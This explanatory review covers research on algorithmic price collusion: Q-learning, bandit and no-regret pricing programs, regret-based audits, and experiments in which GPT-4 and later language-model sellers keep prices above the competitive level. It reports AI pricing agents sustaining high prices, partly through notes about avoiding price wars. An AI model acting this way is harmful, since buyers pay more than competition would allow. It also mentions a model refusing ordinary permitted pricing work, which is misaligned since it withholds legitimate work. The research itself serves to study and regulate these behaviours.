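The typical gain from these cuts, hundredths of a percent, would be about that small with no punishment at all, so its size doesn't show that punishment nearly worked. Two sellers with a Δ of 0.30 charge about 1.56 under the test market's demand formula, and the best undercut from that price raises profit by about 1% for one period. Frick averages the gain over 100 periods, which turns 1% into 0.01% even if the rival never reacts.

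### Too little exploration

A program that stops experimenting too early may never correct a bad estimate. Suppose it tries a price cut a few times while its rival is still choosing at random, records poor profits and then stops exploring. The low estimate stays in its table, so the program keeps its price high by accident. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that insufficient exploration is one cause of what they call "seemingly collusive outcomes".

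If too little exploration were the whole explanation, more of it should make collusion disappear. Den Boer and colleagues varied the speed at which exploration fades in their two-price market, and the opposite happened:

| Exploration parameter β (smaller means more exploration) | First period in which win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium | Share of simulations ending in win-stay-lose-shift or grim triggers |
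|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |

The programs learned punishment strategies more often when they explored more. Calvano and colleagues likewise found fewer equilibria when exploration faded quickly. But the last tenfold increase in exploration hardly changed the result, and 45% of the simulations still didn't end in a punishment strategy. Lack of exploration therefore explains only some of the failures in this market.

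The table also shows that exploring enough to go from 16% to 55% takes a thousand times as long, and a real firm loses money on many of the random prices it tries. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) objects that simulated sellers can explore as much as they need to during training, which helps them reach outcomes that resemble collusion. The objection about exploration is therefore also about time. A firm that explores cheaply and briefly is less likely to end up with a program that punishes, though its program may still charge too much by mistake.

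### Learning about prices the seller did not charge

Q-learning revises only the entry for the price the seller charged. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, in papers from 2021 onwards, compared this with a method that also estimates what the seller's other prices would have earned. They call the usual method asynchronous learning and the alternative synchronous learning.

If two sellers both charge 1.78, each earns 0.322. A synchronous program can use a rough model of demand to work out that charging 1.58 would have earned it 0.353 against the rival's actual price. It can do the same for every price on its list in every period. According to Frick's summary of the results, this speeds up learning dramatically and typically brings prices down to the competitive level.

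Pai and colleagues report that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes also found that asynchronous learning can raise prices even where collusion is not feasible. High prices in such a market must be mistakes. Q-learning doesn't always lead to this mistake, since Calvano and colleagues' sellers came close to the competitive price when they had no memory. But the finding means that high prices alone don't show that sellers punish undercutting.

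The punishments in the standard experiment could still be real. A seller can use a demand model to predict what an undercut would earn today, but not how the rival would respond tomorrow. If the rival retaliates, the 0.353 is a poor guide to what the undercut is worth, and the seller has to learn about the retaliation some other way.

Real firms often know something about their demand, so the synchronous program is at least as plausible as one that learns from nothing. Frick's sellers are an intermediate case. Each update of their neural networks changes the estimates for all prices at once, as in synchronous learning, but they have no economic model and must rely on the profits they observe. Some of them still learned to punish, so collusion does not require updating one price at a time.

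### Does it depend on the algorithm?

If high prices come from something peculiar to Q-learning, other algorithms should behave differently. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares Q-learning with a table to two methods that use neural networks. A deep Q-network estimates the value of each price with a network instead of a table. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the pricing rule directly and learns only from data produced by its current rule.

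The experiments covered three markets: the standard one with logit demand, one where the products are identical and the cheaper seller serves everyone, and a version of the second where neither seller can produce more than a fixed amount. The Q-table programs charged the highest prices and were the least stable. Their results also changed with the information they received, and a program with a higher learning rate than its rival consistently earned more. The neural-network programs generally settled closer to the competitive price. Against Q-table programs that had finished training, they soon earned more than their rivals. Pairing a deep Q-network with PPO made high prices even less likely.

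These results weaken the common argument that if simple programs can learn to collude, sophisticated ones will do so even more easily. Den Boer and colleagues report that *Collusion by mistake*, by Abada, Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov, also found that more sophisticated programs tend to defect to competitive prices.

But more sophisticated algorithms don't always price competitively either. Frick reports that PPO reached a Δ above 0.80 in his market in about 5,000 periods, whereas Deng and colleagues found that it generally priced near the competitive level. Since both studies used the same method, the details of the setup must matter a great deal. Frick's PPO sellers had not learned to punish and charged high prices whatever the rival did. They are the clearest case of mistaken high prices in the recent work, and they reached those prices ten times as fast as the programs that learned to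 punish.

### Choosing a program and meeting a stranger

In most of these experiments, both sellers use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time. *Artificial Collusion* argues that firms would probably need an explicit agreement to match this closely. Q-learning would also be a poor choice for each firm on its own, because the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried did better. Frick's experiment does not answer this objection, since his sellers are identical too. He treats the choice of algorithm as already made and points out that committing to a learning program can be rational if firms are patient or the programs learn fast enough.

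A firm could avoid the problem with a program that adapts to its rival. *Learning to collude in a pricing duopoly* presents an algorithm that learns to collude with a copy of itself and to price competitively against an ordinary rival, which shows that collusive software need not be easy to exploit. But the algorithm's designers wanted it to be able to collude, so it is not an example of autonomous algorithmic collusion.

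*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) examines which pricing programs firms would choose to deploy against unfamiliar rivals. Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the standard market and sorted the resulting pricing policies by how well each did with its training partner and how well it did against an opponent that exploited it as fully as possible. A firm could then choose a competitive policy, a collusive one that is easy to exploit, a collusive one that is hard to exploit, or an untrained one. It also chose how fast the program would keep learning, which gave it ten options in all. The researchers simulated these options against each other for up to 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes, and looked for choices that neither firm would want to change.

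Collusion survived when the firms had equal costs. If both firms chose an easily exploited collusive policy with a high learning rate, neither could gain by switching, and Δ was about 0.70. In a second equilibrium, the firms chose at random among three collusive options, and Δ was about 0.50. Δ exceeded 0.80 for pairs that had trained together. Collusion weakened when the firms had less time or when their programs started with pessimistic estimates of future profit, which is similar to assuming that the rival won't cooperate.

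Collusion did not last when the sellers had unequal costs. When one seller's cost was 1 and the other's 0.8, the low-cost seller did best with a competitive policy and had little reason to cooperate. In the original experiment, Δ was still 0.76 when one seller's cost was half the other's, but those sellers could not choose a different program. Sellers in real markets rarely have identical costs, so this result weakens the case for applying the earlier findings to real markets more than the equal-cost result strengthens it.

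Even the result for equal costs holds only when firms choose among ten Q-learning programs. Deng and colleagues' neural-network sellers beat trained Q-learners, so a firm that could use a neural network might not choose any of the ten. The analysis also assumes that each firm knows its rival's costs.

Luo and colleagues found no credible threats among the trained pairs, meaning no punishments that would be in a seller's interest in every situation where its strategy calls for them. Most of the original programs would fail that standard too. A rival may still lose money by undercutting such a program, but the program is repeating a response it learned in training, which a clever enough opponent may be able to exploit.

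### What the objections leave standing

None of the objections refutes the claim that pricing programs can learn to punish. Programs learned to do so in over 40% of the simulations in the critics' own two-price market, and in some of Frick's. The claim fails where collusion is not feasible or where the seller charges a high price whatever its rival does, and the work on algorithm design and on PPO shows that such cases are not rare. Too little exploration leaves mistakes uncorrected, while more of it produced more punishment. The objections about time, identical programs and unfamiliar rivals concern how often learned punishment would occur outside a simulation. They are strong against Q-learning with a table and somewhat weaker against programs that learn faster.

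For buyers, the difference mainly affects how long the high prices are likely to last. When both sellers charge 1.56, buyers pay about 6% more than under competition, whether or not the sellers would punish a price cut. If the price is a mistake, a seller could raise its profit by about 1% by undercutting, a gain that is easy to overlook when sales fluctuate for other reasons. Larger mistakes are easier to find. At a Δ of 0.80, both sellers charge about 1.74, and one that cut its price to 1.59 would earn nearly 8% more each period until its rival reacted.

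## Can prices rise without threats of punishment?

Prices can rise even when pricing programs cannot punish a rival's price cut, because they never see the rival's price or don't remember it. In some of these markets, the sellers make the same mistake at the same time. In others, prices stay high even though neither seller could do better with different software.

### Sellers that test prices in step

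Much pricing software ignores competitors. It charges a price, records the profit and attributes the result to its own price alone. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), whose paper shares the title *Algorithmic Collusion* with Hettich's, simulated two sellers that both do this in the same market. Production costs nothing, and each seller sells

0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price

The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price 0.80. The sellers do not know the formula and never see each other's prices. At these two prices, the formula gives:

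| Own price | Rival's price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.144 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.192 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each seller charges 0.40 half the time and 0.80 half the time, independently of the other. The low price then earns 0.192 on average and the high price 0.096, so both sellers learn that the low price is better. But if they always switch together, so that their prices match, they see only the outcomes in the first two rows, and the high price looks a third more profitable. Each seller concludes that it would lose a third of its sales by doubling its price, when it would lose all of them if the other seller stayed at 0.40. The high price still looks better as long as the sellers' prices match in more than five-sixths of periods.

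Price cuts are just as hard to judge. If its rival charges 0.80, a seller earns the most by charging about 0.53, which raises its profit from 0.192 to 0.256. But if the rival tests 0.53 in the same period, each earns only 0.170, and the cut appears to lower profit.

The sellers end up testing in step because of how they choose what to test. They use an algorithm called UCB, for upper confidence bound. In its basic form, it charges the price with the highest value of

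average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the current period and n is how often the seller has charged that price. After 1,000 periods the bonus is 1.18 for a price tried 10 times and 0.17 for one tried 500 times, so neglected prices get another chance. Apart from breaking ties, nothing in this rule is random. Two sellers with similar records therefore choose similar prices, unless random swings in profit make their records diverge.

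Hansen and colleagues varied the size of these swings a hundredfold. They gave the sellers a refined version of UCB and 91 possible prices, and ran each simulation for two million periods. Final prices were statistically indistinguishable from the competitive price of 0.40 when the swings were large, and from the monopoly price of 0.80 when they were small. The share of simulations in which the two final prices were within a cent of each other rose from 3% with large swings to 69% with small ones.

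Two further tests support this explanation. When the sellers instead picked a price at random in 1% of periods and otherwise charged the price with the best average profit, prices were competitive at every noise level. Prices reached the monopoly level at every noise level when one seller matched the other's price. The effect seems to need a fairly stable market, because when the random swings grew over time, Hansen and colleagues found median prices of only 0.44 to 0.53.

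UCB has the same tendency in a different market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of seven conventional learning algorithms in a market with identical goods and no random noise in profits. Two UCB sellers ended up with prices 93% of the way from cost to the highest price buyers would pay.

Prices do not always rise when sellers ignore their rivals. In a 2015 model by William Cooper and two colleagues, each seller fits a straight demand line to its own past prices and sales. Prices become competitive if the sellers already know the line's slope, and reach the monopoly level if they know its intercept instead. If they know neither, prices can settle above or below the competitive level, depending on the starting prices.

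### Estimates that move together

Random testing solved the problem for Hansen and colleagues' sellers, but it does not always work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) show that programs can coordinate even if each experiments randomly and independently, which they call spontaneous coupling.

In one example, two sellers offer identical goods, have no costs and can charge only 0.5 or 2. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and demand is 3 minus the lower price. Each seller earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If they charge different prices, the cheaper one earns 1.25 and the other nothing. Each seller therefore earns more by charging 0.5, whatever the rival charges.

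Suppose both sellers use Q-learning without memory and give no weight to future profit. Each program then keeps two estimates, one of the profit from each price. If it chooses at random in 10% of periods, it charges the price with the higher estimate 95% of the time and updates that estimate 19 times as often as the other.

Prices then move in a cycle. While both sellers charge 2, their estimates for that price are close to 1. Occasional tests of 0.5 earn 1.25, so the estimate for 0.5 slowly rises until one seller switches to it. The other then earns nothing at 2 and soon switches too. With both at 0.5, each earns 0.625, and the estimate for 0.5 falls quickly because the programs update it in almost every period. They rarely test 2, so their estimates for it stay close to 1. Once the estimate for 0.5 drops below the estimate for 2, both sellers go back to 2.

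The estimates are roughly accurate for the periods they come from. A price of 2 earns about 1 when the rival also charges 2, and a price of 0.5 earns 0.625 when the rival also charges 0.5. But the programs compare profits earned against different rival prices, so the comparison is a poor predictor of what either price would earn now.

More exploration can break the cycle, but it may take an impractical amount. Banchio and Mantegazza calculate how much in a simpler game. Two players with $2 each decide whether to put their money into a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and which they then share equally. Each does better by keeping its money, but both do better if both invest. Joint investment can last only if the probability of a random choice is below

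1 − √((2 − g)/g)

When g is 1.8, this limit is two-thirds, but researchers typically use 10% or less. At 10%, coupling is possible for any g above about 1.11, though whether it occurs depends on the players' initial estimates. Coupled players invest at least half the time.

The formula assumes that both programs start with the same estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations with different starting estimates were chaotic but had similar averages. The formula also assumes that the programs explore equally often, a special case that *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) extends in simulations.

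Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found in simulations that synchronous learning, in which a program also learns from prices it did not charge, brings prices down. Banchio and Mantegazza later explained why. When both sellers charge 2, a synchronous program calculates that 0.5 would have earned 1.25, so it switches. When both charge 0.5, it calculates that 2 would have earned nothing. Its estimate for 2 then falls toward zero as fast as its estimate for 0.5 adjusts, so no outdated high estimate remains to make the sellers return to 2.

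Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that if one action is best for a program whatever its rivals do, a program that learns about all actions equally fast will find it, no matter what software its rivals use. In a market with 100 prices between 0.01 and 10 and a cost of 2, sellers that learn this way can settle only on one of the two equilibrium prices, about 2.03 and 2.13.

Equal learning speeds may also explain why a little random testing was enough for Hansen and colleagues' sellers. They averaged all past profits from each price, so a new result changed the average more if they had rarely tried that price. This makes up for some of the difference in how often prices are tested, whereas Q-learning with a constant learning rate gives every new result the same weight.

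### External regret and swap regret

A coupled seller could find its mistake by checking its past prices against the rival's. Regret measures how much more a seller would have earned if it had replaced its past prices according to a fixed rule and the rival's prices had stayed the same. How much a seller can learn from regret depends on which rules the seller considers.

Suppose two sellers of identical goods with no costs can charge 2, 3 or 5. One customer comes each day and buys from the cheaper seller, and if prices are equal, each seller gets half the sale. The only competitive price is 2, because undercutting pays at 3 and at 5. Now suppose that both sellers charge 5 on two days and 2 on the third. Each earns 2.5 + 2.5 + 1 = 6. The alternatives would have earned:

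| Rule for replacing past prices | Profit over three days |
|---|---|
| Keep them as they were | 6 |
| Charge 2 every day | 5 |
| Charge 3 every day | 6 |
| Charge 5 every day | 5 |
| Charge 3 whenever the seller charged 5 | 7 |

External regret is how much more the seller would have earned by charging the best single price every day. Here it is zero, because no single price would have earned more than 6. Swap regret also covers rules that give each price its own replacement wherever it occurred. The last rule in the table does this and gains 1, so the seller's swap regret is 1. A program has no external regret, or no swap regret, if that regret per period shrinks to zero over time whatever the rival does.

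If the sellers repeated this pattern forever, buyers would pay 4 on average, twice the competitive price, and neither seller would have any external regret. For example, a seller who charged 3 every day would win the sale on the two expensive days but lose it on the cheap one. In 2010 Uri Nadav and Georgios Piliouras proved that such patterns exist in price competition, and *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) constructs another.

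Two sellers without swap regret cannot sustain high prices. When a seller charges the highest price that either still uses regularly, the rival charges the same or less, so the seller gets at most half the sale. If the rival often matches that price, the seller would earn more by charging one step less whenever it would have charged the highest price. If the rival is nearly always cheaper, the seller earns next to nothing and would earn more by switching to the lowest available price. In both cases, replacing only the highest price raises profit, so a seller without swap regret must stop charging it. The same argument then applies to the next price down.

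On an evenly spaced price list that starts one step above cost, the process ends two steps above cost. A seller there earns a margin of two steps on half the market. Undercutting would earn it a margin of one step on the whole market, which is the same profit. Bichler and colleagues write that each seller earns at most the margin of a single step. This is almost nothing when the prices on the list are close together.

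*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that two sellers without external regret still reach competitive prices if their programs are also "mean-based". A mean-based program rarely charges a price that would have earned clearly less than another against the rival's past prices. Many standard algorithms are mean-based. But the time bound in the proof contains a factor of k^(3k), where k is the number of prices a seller can choose from. For 20 prices that factor is about 10^78, so the bound can't be used to estimate how long a real market would take.

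The simulations by Bichler and colleagues show more about how long prices take to settle. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 reached competitive prices within ten million periods, including pairs whose algorithm guarantees only low external regret. When both sellers learned from every price on the list, they settled within 10,000 periods, or about five weeks if prices change every five minutes. When neither did, the median time was 600,000 periods, or nearly six years at the same rate.

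### A seller that optimizes against a learner

The guarantee of competitive prices holds only if both sellers have no swap regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study what happens when only one seller commits to a no-swap-regret program. Firms change prices far more often than they replace their software, so a rival can treat the installed program as fixed and look for the most profitable response to it.

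In the basic model, two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make. Each chooses from a list of at least 20 evenly spaced prices, the highest of which is 1. Total sales are the same at every price, so the monopoly price is 1. One seller, the learner, installs a program with no external regret, and the other, the optimizer, then picks its own program. Each seller observes the probabilities its rival used to choose a price, which is more than a real seller would see.

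If the optimizer earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, the average price provably stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however closely spaced the listed prices are. The learner also earns a fixed share of the monopoly profit, so the seller using it has little reason to object.

Suppose the optimizer draws each price at random between 0 and 1 and never reacts to anything. A learner that charges p makes the sale whenever the draw is above p, so it earns p × (1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 0.5. The learner must therefore come to charge about 0.5 nearly all the time, because otherwise it would earn less on average than if it had always charged 0.5. The optimizer then makes the sale whenever it draws a price below 0.5 and earns 0.125 on average, while the learner earns 0.25. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although competition would have pushed the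 price almost to zero.

To earn more than it would from random pricing, an optimizer must often charge high prices. If its average profit is c, it must charge c/2 or more in at least a fraction c/2 of periods. The learner could have charged c/2 throughout and won at least half the sale in each of those periods, for an average profit of at least c²/8. Since the learner has no external regret, it must earn about that much or more.

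These minimum profits are very low. For a c of 0.4, the learner's is only 0.02. But when Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the optimizer's best fixed lottery for lists of up to 200 prices, buyers paid about 74% of the monopoly price on average. With 100 prices, this lottery makes every price from 0.36 to 0.98 about equally profitable for the learner. It would make the sale about 92% of the time at 0.40 and about 46% at 0.80, earning roughly 0.37 either way. Slightly raising the probability of prices near the top of the lottery leads the learner to choose 0.98. The optimizer then undercuts the learner in some periods and lets it make the sale in others, and each earns about 0.37.

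A fixed lottery cannot punish the rival, because it does not depend on what the rival does. Yet if the learner has no swap regret, the optimizer can gain almost nothing by switching to another program, even one that reacts to the learner's prices. The learner also cannot do noticeably better against the lottery. The two programs are therefore an approximate equilibrium even if the firms choose them at the same time. The results also extend to a version of logit demand.

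### Can punishment serve as a test for collusion?

Harrington treats punishment as what separates collusion from a failure to optimize, as do Calvano and colleagues. Sellers that test in step do fail to optimize, since one that charges 0.80 could earn a third more by cutting its price to 0.53. But if both corrected this mistake, each would eventually earn 0.144 instead of 0.192. This weakens the argument that firms would soon drop such programs, because a firm that dropped one would gain only until its rival adjusted.

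The lottery and the learner fit neither category. Neither seller could do noticeably better, and neither program contains an explicit threat. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to expand to cover such cases.

One could reply that the learner does, in effect, threaten the optimizer. The optimizer could undercut 0.98 in every period, but it does not because the learner would soon lower its own price. That expectation deters price cuts just as a punishment would. However, competitive sellers also lower their prices after being undercut, so a ban on such reactions would ban ordinary competition.

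Comparing the two sellers' regret may be a better way to tell them apart. If the optimizer had charged 0.97 in every period against the learner's actual prices, it would have earned 0.97 instead of 0.37. Its regret is large, even though its program is nearly the best available, because regret doesn't account for how the learner would have reacted. The regret-based audits that Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) proposed in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* could therefore single out the optimizer. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Jason Hartline has since argued that some supracompetitive outcomes are better described as non-competitive behavior by a single seller than as collusion.

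Looking for punishments can also produce false alarms. In Banchio and Mantegazza's cycle, one seller cuts its price, the other follows, and after a brief period of low prices both return to the high price. The programs have no memory of past prices and are only revising their estimates, but the pattern looks like a price war that punishes a seller for undercutting. An experimenter could tell the difference by switching off learning before forcing a price cut, because a program without memory would then keep charging the same price. A competition authority with only price records could not run that test.

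## Do language models price above the competitive level?

The pricing programs described so far started with no knowledge of markets and had to learn from their own sales. Large language models have already learned from enormous amounts of text, some of it about prices and competition, so a firm can describe the task in ordinary English and ask for a price. Fish and colleagues tested what happens when two competing sellers both do this.

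In a talk in April 2025, Fish and colleagues argued that language models avoid two objections to Q-learning, namely that it takes too long to learn and that a rival can easily exploit it. The argument about time is strong. At the middle of the grid, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. The language-model markets ran for only 300 periods, or 25 hours if prices change every five minutes, and prices were high by the end. (Speed has its own cost, since every new price requires a query to the model. Bichler and colleagues point out that this matters for cheap goods.)

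The argument about exploitation is weaker. It rests on the observation that language models do well in many kinds of tasks, and later tests gave mixed results: a language model took advantage of a slow learner but lost out to a faster one. Bichler and colleagues paired a language-model seller with an algorithm that learns only from its own profits, in a market with identical goods. The language model earned 63% of the two sellers' joint profit in a single run of 300 periods. But when the rival also used the language model's prices to calculate what each of its own possible prices would have earned, the rival took 71%. It priced slightly below the language model's high price until the language model stopped charging that price after about 200 periods.

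### Two sellers and their notes

The main experiment uses the standard test market, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices and costs by 3.2 in a third of the runs and by 10 in another third, in case the model treats larger numbers differently. Prices below are in the original units.

In each period, each seller sends the model a new request. It contains the cost per unit, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of up to 100 past periods with both sellers' prices and the seller's own sales and profit. It does not give the demand formula or indicate whether the rival is a person or a program. The model has no memory between requests, so it also writes down plans and insights, which the seller includes in the next request. The sellers cannot exchange messages, so they learn about each other only through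 prices.

To choose a model, Fish and colleagues first had five models set prices for a seller without competitors. Only GPT-4, a model from 2023, found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 refused to set a price in two of its three runs, in one case because its advice might "take advantage of consumers". When the researchers erased GPT-4's written notes after every period, it found the monopoly price in only 6 of 12 runs, compared with all 12 when it could keep them.

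All requests begin with instructions that make long-run profit the top priority and ask the model to explore many pricing strategies. They do not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. The researchers compared two versions:

- The profit version adds that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The sales version adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

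They ran each version 21 times, with both sellers using the same one, and looked at the last 50 periods. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the sales version, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit corresponded to a Δ of about 0.55. With the profit version, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profit was close to the monopoly level.

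### How much the wording matters

The sales version of the instructions does not give GPT-4 any new information. Fish and colleagues asked sellers with each version whether charging less than a competitor typically sells more, and both versions produced 20 yes answers out of 20. The emphasis of the instructions therefore seems to matter more than the information in them.

However, the two versions also differ in how much they encourage experimentation. The sales version permits "risky or aggressive" experiments and tells the model to settle on a strategy only once it is confident that no other earns more. The profit version discourages experiments that lose money. Prices may have been higher with the profit version simply because the sellers tried fewer alternatives.

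In an auction experiment, two GPT-4 bidders repeatedly competed for an item that was worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's full value, leaving no profit. The instructions were identical except that some bidders were reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, and others that higher bids win more often. In 12 runs with each reminder, bidders reminded about payments earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, and those reminded about winning earned 0.6%. Perfect collusion, with both bidding next to nothing, would have earned each of them about 50%.

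Telling sellers to put less value on future profit had almost no effect on prices. At Harrington's suggestion, Fish and colleagues changed the sales version to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Impatience should make collusion harder, but the average price in 12 runs was 1.685, against 1.689 before. The plans were also 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future made the model give it more weight. A simpler explanation is that the instruction is consistent with almost any discount factor (δ) below 1, and in this market a δ of about 0.4 is enough to sustain the monopoly price.

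Other researchers have found both weaker and stronger effects of wording. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested a similar pair of instructions on eight models in a market with three sellers. A sentence about lower prices increasing sales reduced GPT-5's Δ from 0.38 to 0.16 but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.02 to 0.35. Neither change was statistically significant, but with only three runs of each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

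*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that telling language models to avoid collusion, without explaining how, pushed prices below the competitive level and almost down to cost. Instructions can therefore lower prices a great deal, but a regulator would have trouble knowing which wording produces competitive prices.

### Newer models and less tidy markets

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, and set it to reason at length before answering. They used only the profit version, again in 21 runs, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording as GPT-4. The table compares the results they report as averages, with Δ calculated from mean profit.

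| Sellers | Mean price (median) | Mean profit per seller (median) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0 |
| GPT-4, sales version | 1.689 (1.663) | 0.286 (0.284) | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, sales version preferring earlier profit | 1.685 (1.680) | 0.283 (0.289) | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit version | 1.79 (1.72) | 0.272 (0.292) | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.925 | 0.337 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 still charged far more than the competitive price, but it did not come as close to monopoly profit as GPT-4 had with the same instructions. Two sellers who always charged its average price of 1.79 would each earn 0.325, but the GPT-5.2 sellers earned only 0.272, about as much as if both had always charged 1.60. Prices must have varied a lot between sellers, between runs or over time, and some of the high prices probably did little to raise the sellers' profits.

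Other recent models also price above the competitive level, though by very different amounts. In markets with two sellers, Lee and Park measured a Δ of 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.56 for GPT-5. Most of the smaller models they tested earned less than the competitive profit. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also concludes that the tendency to collude "is a property of the model".

Fish and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 still sets high prices in less favorable markets. In one test, demand changed at random each period. Prices stayed high, but the test was mild because the changes moved sales by only 3 to 4% at a price of 1.80. In another, one seller's product had a quality of 2.75 instead of 2. Both sellers still charged supracompetitive prices, and the one with the better product charged more and earned more. In this second test, which had 12 runs for each of the two versions of the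 instructions, the difference between the versions was only marginally significant.

Both sellers also charged supracompetitive prices when one used the profit version of the instructions and the other used the sales version. The seller with the profit version charged more than its rival and earned less. It charged less than it did against a copy of itself, so it adapted somewhat, but not enough to stop its rival from profiting at its expense. In their talk, Fish and colleagues reported that prices were also supracompetitive when a language model faced a Q-learning seller.

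Bichler and colleagues independently reproduced the main result. With a similar set-up, their language-model sellers priced close to the monopoly level in the standard market. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the goods were identical and the cheaper seller served everyone. But they also found that setting up the sellers in other ways lowered prices.

### Planting a sentence in the notes

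Nobody can yet tell from a language model's internal calculations why it chose a price. But these sellers also write down their plans, and some of the plans mention price wars. This could be evidence that the sellers keep prices high because they expect retaliation. The plans may also be plausible business advice that has no influence on the price.

Fish and colleagues tested this by changing the notes, a method they call implantation. They returned a finished run to an early period and replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, such as one advising against "drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". They also erased the seller's insights, in case these contradicted the new plan, and left everything else the same. They then compared the price the model set with the price from the same period of the original run.

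They did this with three different sentences for both sellers in periods 2 to 13 of all 42 runs, giving 3,024 comparisons. Prices were 0.039 higher on average with the new sentence. The researchers put this at about 5% of the monopoly markup, but it is closer to 4% of the two-seller markup of 0.925. The increase was 0.058 with the sales version of the instructions and 0.020 with the profit version.

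The original runs still had their insights and full plans, so erasing these might have changed prices by itself. A second test makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers again erased the insights but used sentences about undercutting the rival, and prices fell by 0.038. Since the erasing was the same in both tests, the difference of 0.077 between them must come from the sentences, which means the notes do influence prices.

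It is less clear that the prospect of a price war raised prices. All three sentences also include advice against large price cuts or constant undercutting, and a model that followed this advice would charge more even without expecting retaliation. A sentence that warned of price wars without recommending a price would have been a better test. The test also covers only the start of each run, when the seller has little market data and may rely more on its notes, while the main results come from the last 50 periods. The 3,024 comparisons come from just 42 runs, so they are less independent than the statistical test assumes.

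A larger limitation is that the sellers hardly ever wrote about price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans used the term, so fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 25,000 plans mentioned a price war. Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and 60% of those 221 came from sellers with the profit version. Planting such a rare thought shows what it does when it is present, but cannot show that it caused high prices in the many periods when nobody had written it down.

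Fish and colleagues reply that the profit version may make the model avoid price wars without saying so, which would explain why the planted sentence had less effect there. That is possible, but the effect would also be smaller if these sellers were keeping their prices up for some other reason. When the researchers sorted all the sentences into 20 topics, the topic most typical of the profit version was keeping the price within a range that had been profitable so far. A seller that does this may never find out whether a lower price would earn more. The next most typical topic was reducing production costs, which the sellers could not do. Undercutting was the topic most typical of the sales version.

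Concern about the rival's reaction may be more common in other experiments. Bichler and colleagues looked for a broader set of themes, including avoiding price wars, preserving high margins and returning to a high price after a period of low prices. At least one of these themes appeared in 94% of the notes from sellers set up much like those of Fish and colleagues.

### Do the sellers punish price cuts?

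To see whether sellers reacted to each other, Fish and colleagues estimated how each seller's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous period. They used periods 101 to 300 and allowed each seller in each run to have its own usual price level. For the profit version, the result was

price = usual level + 0.484 × own last price + 0.103 × rival's last price

For the sales version, the two coefficients were 0.280 and 0.022, and the second was marginally significant. A seller therefore tended to lower its price after its rival did, and the reduction faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues say this is consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, which was steeper and more persistent with the profit version.

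The pattern is also consistent with ordinary competition, because a seller usually does best to lower its price when its rival does. In the test market, the best response falls from 1.662 to 1.555 when the rival's price drops from 1.925 to 1.662, about 0.4 for every 1 the rival cuts. A seller that maximized only the next period's profit and expected its rival's price to stay the same would therefore react about four times as strongly as the language models did.

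Taken literally, the estimated reaction is too weak to keep prices high. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and one cuts its price to 1.662 for a single period, which earns it an extra 0.075. The rival would then lower its price by about 0.027, and roughly half of the remaining reduction would disappear in each later period. This would cost the undercutter about 0.026 in total, a third of its gain. Even a permanent cut would be profitable, because the rival's price would fall only to about 1.87.

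The equation may be a poor guide to large price cuts, since it averages over the price changes that happened to occur. A model might ignore a small cut but respond harshly to a large one. A forced price cut, like the one in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, would be the best test. Fish and colleagues could rewind a run to any period and change one thing, but they used this to change the notes, not the price.

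### Is "collusion" the right word?

The results fit the broad definition of algorithmic collusion because the models set high prices when instructed only to seek profit. But a Q-learning seller that punishes price cuts has learned to do so entirely from its own market, whereas a language model's training text describes price wars and how firms avoid them, and may include research on algorithmic collusion, as Fish and colleagues suggest. The experiments show that a language model does not need to be told to keep prices high, but not that it worked out how to do so from scratch.

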